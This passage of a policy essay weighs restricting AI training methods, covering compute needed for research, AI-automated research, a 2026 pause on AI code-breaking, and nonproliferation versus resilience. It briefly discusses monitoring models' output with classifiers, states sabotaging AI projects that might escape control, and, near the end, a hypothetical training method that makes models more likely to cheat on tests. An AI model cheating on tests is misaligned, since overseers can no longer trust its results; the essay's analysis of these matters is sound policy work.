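But cutting research effort by 90% might slow progress by much less than 90%, because many labs now duplicate one another's work. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, research would continue at 32% of its former speed, and the limit would allow four times as much after four years, which is still much better than 81 times.

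The threat of prison is a good deterrent for ordinary engineers, but not for those whose governments have ordered the work. A ban might therefore end nearly all open research and leave most of the remaining work in a few secret state programmes, which are the hardest to find.

### How many chips it takes to invent a method

Inspectors could rely more on monitoring chips and less on informants if discovering new methods took a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 series. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

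Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under two kinds of limit. Limiting total operations to roughly 10^21 FLOP, the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting hardware to the equivalent of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the invention of methods dramatically, and that American chip controls probably haven't slowed it much in rival countries.

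Some important ideas took very little compute to develop. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could in principle do in about 42 minutes. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the result hadn't changed. Some of these did need many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, which divides the memory used in training among many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, though hardly any total compute.

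These figures leave out much of the compute that research takes. Barnett counts only the experiments that the papers report, which omits failed attempts. He also counts only the first paper on each idea, although proving that the idea works at scale often takes more compute later. The 36 innovations are all ones that Meta or DeepSeek went on to use in full-sized models. A researcher with eight H100s in 2017 could have invented many of them, but couldn't have known which would still help in a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

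A hidden group would have serious trouble testing whether its ideas work at scale. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Eight H100s could finish a 10^21 FLOP experiment in about a day and a half, but repeating it at 10^24 FLOP would take four years. The group could quickly collect promising ideas but would have no good way to choose among them. It would have to either gamble on a few or find a larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

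The compute used to develop new methods is also growing. Barnett found that total FLOP rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a measurable amount. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, the amount the draft treaty forbids in a single training run. A compute limit might then slow research substantially, though researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it. Barnett expects that under a limit they would run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small computers.

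He left out post-training, where a hidden group might do best because it could start from an open-weight model. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, for example, would take less than a tenth of the compute that the draft treaty allows without approval. There is no comparable study of how much compute it takes to invent post-training methods.

### When AI systems do the research

All these plans assume that research needs skilled people, who are scarce and might reveal a secret project. That assumption is weakening as AI does more of the research. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. If they do all of it, a secret project would need only compute.

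This would hurt the measures that he considers best for finding secret projects. As an invented example, suppose each member of a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year and they decide independently. With n members, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.98^n

That is 64% for a team of fifty. If AI systems replaced all but five of them, the figure would fall to 10%. Interviews and monitoring of people's jobs would also become less useful, because fewer people would be doing the research.

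A model that can do research is also easy to copy. Training a scientist takes years, but anyone with the model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Stealing one file could therefore provide an entire research staff, so a government that wanted to contain training methods would have to guard the weights of any model capable of inventing them.

Automation would make known companies easier to monitor, though. An AI system's prompts, code and output pass through a computer that can record them, and few people would object on privacy grounds to recording everything a program does. Scher suggests running classifiers on everything that models write on declared chips to detect forbidden research. This would work only if inspectors had found nearly all the chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

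An AI model can think through a research problem with so little compute that the work may be hard to detect. Claude needed 14 million tokens for its 3-SAT algorithm, which a server could write in about four hours at an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second. A model working on AI methods would use more compute because, unlike mathematics, that research requires training experiments, but the thinking itself might take place on an undeclared machine.

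Another option is to stop companies from building models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and requires the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Companies would resist because programming is one of the main things customers pay for. Testers also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, since someone might find a better way to bring it out.

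What this kind of rule must cover depends on when it is adopted. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues focused on preventing new training because existing models did not obviously have the ability to advance AI research much just by running. They warned that once models had that ability, governments would also have to control their use, with more intrusive inspections.

The draft treaty accepts that nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so K2 would fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. K2 is weak at research by the standards of late 2026, but a better open model of the same size would fit there too.

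## The case for and against restricting ideas

If a government could keep some training methods from most outsiders for six months or a year, whether it should try would depend on what people would do with the time and what drawbacks the rules would have. The US government is already trying something similar on a small scale. In 2026, it asked AI companies to stop one line of research because the results could be dangerous if they spread.

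### The pause in AI code-breaking

From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it.

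VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that all three had, with Anthropic holding off since October and Google since November. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes based on different mathematics. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the older codes while testing unreleased models. The two companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

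The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible NSA rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit how commercial users may apply AI to find weaknesses. These rules would go further than the agency's voluntary review of papers around 1980 because they would restrict who may do the research.

This restriction has better prospects than most restrictions on ideas because officials can recognise a dangerous result and few companies can produce one. Safer codes also already exist, so the restriction could end once enough people have switched to them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

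But the pause covers the results of using a model, not the methods for training it. If the models became good at code-breaking because they became better at mathematics in general, they will become better code-breakers as labs keep improving them. In their statement, the companies also defend the research itself, arguing that people come to trust a code because it survives attacks, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They add that American labs "are not the only research labs".

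### Spending a lead on safety

A more ambitious reason for secrecy is that a lab with a lead has time to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which separated the short-term effects of publishing code and algorithms from the long-term ones.

He judged the short-term effects mostly good, since a method costs almost nothing to copy and publishing it lets more people use it. The effect on research over several years is less clear. Labs that share results avoid repeating one another's work, but they may invest less if they can't profit from their ideas. A rule against publishing would still let labs profit, so it would hinder research mainly by making them duplicate work. A ban on the research itself would also prevent discoveries.

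Bostrom worried that, in the long term, openness would make the race to build very advanced AI too close. In his example, making such a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. In a close race, a lab that spends those six months on safety may lose its lead to a less careful one. It also can't stay competitive if it uses a safety measure that makes its AI run a hundred times slower.

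Secrecy might give a lab enough of a lead for the six-month pause, but probably not for the slower AI. By the earlier formula, a lab with as many chips as its rivals leads by about six months if its secret methods roughly halve the compute it needs, which a few good insights could achieve. But if better methods cut the cost of running AI threefold a year, they take more than four years to make up for a hundredfold slowdown. The lab can also use its six months only once, and it may prefer to use them to sell a better product. A government that protected a lab's methods for the sake of safety would need some way to make the lab use its lead for that purpose.

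The choice also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom pointed out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, since it might cure diseases. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent them from existing. However, he expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress.

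He suggested that labs might publish now and stop later. If very advanced AI is far off, today's methods will have spread by the time they matter, so hiding them gains little. He acknowledged that a lab that can stop publishing at any time hasn't credibly promised to share the benefits. Labs would also need to know when to stop. In 2017 this reasoning favoured publication, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and it is much harder to be confident that the critical period is far off.

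### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask only whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse than it prevents. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits of publication, so a paper could make misuse more likely and still be worth publishing.

Publishing a method helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply it but could not discover it themselves. It helps defenders in the same position only if an effective defence exists and they have the means to put it in place. Both conditions usually hold for software flaws, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users.

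Locks are different. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key, which was expensive and had to be done building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed the software rule without checking whether it suited AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of its GPT-2 language model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, including that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show how easy it was.

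But many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases.

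They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This advice is sensible for a field that can agree on a rule, but less helpful to an American lab if a Chinese competitor will publish regardless.

Training methods are harder to classify as offensive or defensive than fake voices are, because most have no particular connection with either use. Attackers and defenders also differ in their access to models. A hospital that wants to protect its network can pay to use a strong model without knowing how to train one, while a criminal whom AI companies refuse to serve gains more from learning how to improve an open-weight model. Publishing a cheap post-training method may therefore favour attackers at first.

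### Nonproliferation or resilience

One of the best-known cases for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It calls on governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and to protect both model weights and research ideas.

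They want only enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle, but they consider it implausible to stop a superpower's spies. They write that a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. In their view, stopping the spies would mean removing these researchers, which would send talent abroad, and moving the remaining staff somewhere isolated. They call such measures "ineffective, self-destructive" and likely to raise the risk of conflict.

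This is a large concession, because keeping methods from China is one of the main reasons people give for restricting them. Terrorists rarely have the chips to use a new pretraining method. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Their argument is therefore a good case for guarding weights but a weaker one for guarding ideas, except for methods that a small group could apply to a model it already has.

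Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how secrecy could make rivals more dangerous to each other. They expect states to sabotage a foreign AI project that seems likely to dominate them or escape control. A state that can't see what a rival is building may assume the worst, so they suggest letting AI systems inspect data centres and report only whether the owner is following the rules.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They argue that many organisations already share their training methods, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt ever more intrusive controls. They also argue that a country that relied on those controls would be poorly protected if a model leaked.

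Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks. For example, companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could pay experts to look for flaws in hospital and power grid networks. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to automated tools that for years have found software flaws on a superhuman scale. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

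In 2026 the two argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nonproliferation might delay the spread of methods by only a few months and that governments would keep asking for more power. They challenged supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop, and whether they would restrict researchers' movement between countries. The code-breaking pause gives some support to the worry about growing government power, since officials who asked for a pause in the autumn were discussing security clearances by December.

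The best reply is that resilience takes time to build. If hospitals need two years to secure their networks, delaying attackers' access to a dangerous tool by six months reduces the hospitals' exposure from 24 months to 18, provided they start work immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a short head start can help defenders and admit that governments have done too little to build resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to build it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments would use the time, and whether they would later give up their powers to restrict ideas.

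The case against restricting ideas depends less than one might expect on whether AI is "normal". The reply *AI is not normal technology* rejects that premise but says the policy conclusions may be right, because slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

### How much a short lead is worth

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that countries should not drop safety rules to win an AI race, because they would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary lead. His main evidence is that leads don't last. In a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, an academic test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, though this may be partly because both sides were approaching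 the maximum score.

Supporters of racing could answer that a few months might be decisive if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Abiri accepts that a year's superiority could justify the trade if, for example, it let a country secure its critical infrastructure. Supporters of secrecy could answer that leads are short because methods leak. But OpenAI and Google had stopped describing how they trained their main models by the spring of 2023, and the gap still closed. This is evidence that the moderate secrecy companies practised then doesn't protect a lead, though it doesn't show what much stricter security would achieve.

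Abiri's argument is stronger against racing than against withholding a method. A lead of a few months is a poor reason to abandon safety testing, but withholding a method to keep that lead may allow time for some testing.

### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy excludes people who might notice mistakes. Bostrom thought this would particularly harm safety research. Developers get clear feedback when a model fails at a task, but they can more easily persuade themselves that it is safe, so they need outsiders' opinions more about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their employees have enough access to study those models in depth.

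A restriction is even harder to check when the government keeps the restriction itself secret. VandeHei approves of how officials and companies handled the encryption problem, but also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration still hadn't published its framework for approving models in October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Lawmakers had already attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they wanted to help a competitor.

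Restrictions also tend to favour the companies that already have the best methods. But according to Bostrom's analysis, if everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, usually rich companies and governments. If algorithms are secret, a small group could overtake them with a single breakthrough. Publishing methods would therefore spread power less widely than its supporters might hope, but it would still let universities and small companies work with the best techniques.

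Some of the harm would fall on individual researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to change laws that limit background checks to prevent discrimination, and want the government to share information about dismissed employees it considers serious security risks. A mistake in that information could end a researcher's career, and researchers with family in China would be the most likely to come under suspicion.

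### Four compromises and one method

Governments and labs have options between publishing everything and banning research. A hypothetical example helps compare them. A lab discovers a post-training reward method that takes two pages to describe. For $20,000, a small team could use it to make an open-weight model much better at long computer tasks, including breaking into networks and repairing them. The lab also finds that the method makes models more likely to cheat on tests.

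**Delayed publication.** The lab could wait before publishing. How much this achieves depends on how soon somebody else publishes the same method. If others would do so at an average rate of r times a month, an embargo of T months delays the method's release by an average of:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

When r is 0.1, a six-month embargo gains 4.5 months and a one-year embargo gains 7.0. When r is 0.5, they gain 1.9 and 2.0 months, so the extra six months of embargo add about three days. A long embargo is useful only for methods that others are unlikely to find, unlike DeepSeek's unpublished clipping setting, for which the DAPO team soon found a substitute.

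The time is also wasted if defenders don't know they need to prepare. A researcher who finds a software flaw can privately warn the company that made the program, but no single company can fix the problem here, because the new method threatens every badly protected network.

**Review of narrow categories.** A government could ask to see only papers about subjects such as code-breaking or dangerous viruses. It would miss this method if the lab had tested it only on ordinary office work. Reviewers could catch it by requiring a hacking test for every new post-training method, but the review would then no longer be limited to a narrow category.

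The lab could share only its safety results, publishing its finding about cheating and a way to detect it but withholding the training recipe. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Other labs would learn what to look for, but they couldn't reproduce the finding or test whether the detector works on other versions of the method.

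Safety and capability are often hard to separate. RLHF improved both, and DeepSeek's warning about neural reward models would help a competitor as well as a safety researcher.

The lab could share the recipe privately through a trusted exchange with other leading labs, government specialists and selected safety researchers. They could reproduce the cheating and look for remedies, and the labs would have less reason to race one another. But every new participant could leak the recipe, and competition law might limit what rival companies can share. Somebody would also have to choose the members, a problem that officials failed to solve for the bird flu papers in 2012. An exchange limited to American companies would not stop a Chinese lab from finding the method and publishing it.

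For this method, the best choice is probably a delay of a few months combined with a small exchange that lets safety researchers study the cheating. Hospitals and other defenders don't need the recipe, so the lab could give them supervised use of the improved model to find and repair flaws in their own networks. If someone else published the recipe in the meantime, the lab should end the delay at once, because attackers would already have the method and further secrecy would only withhold what the lab knows about the method's faults.
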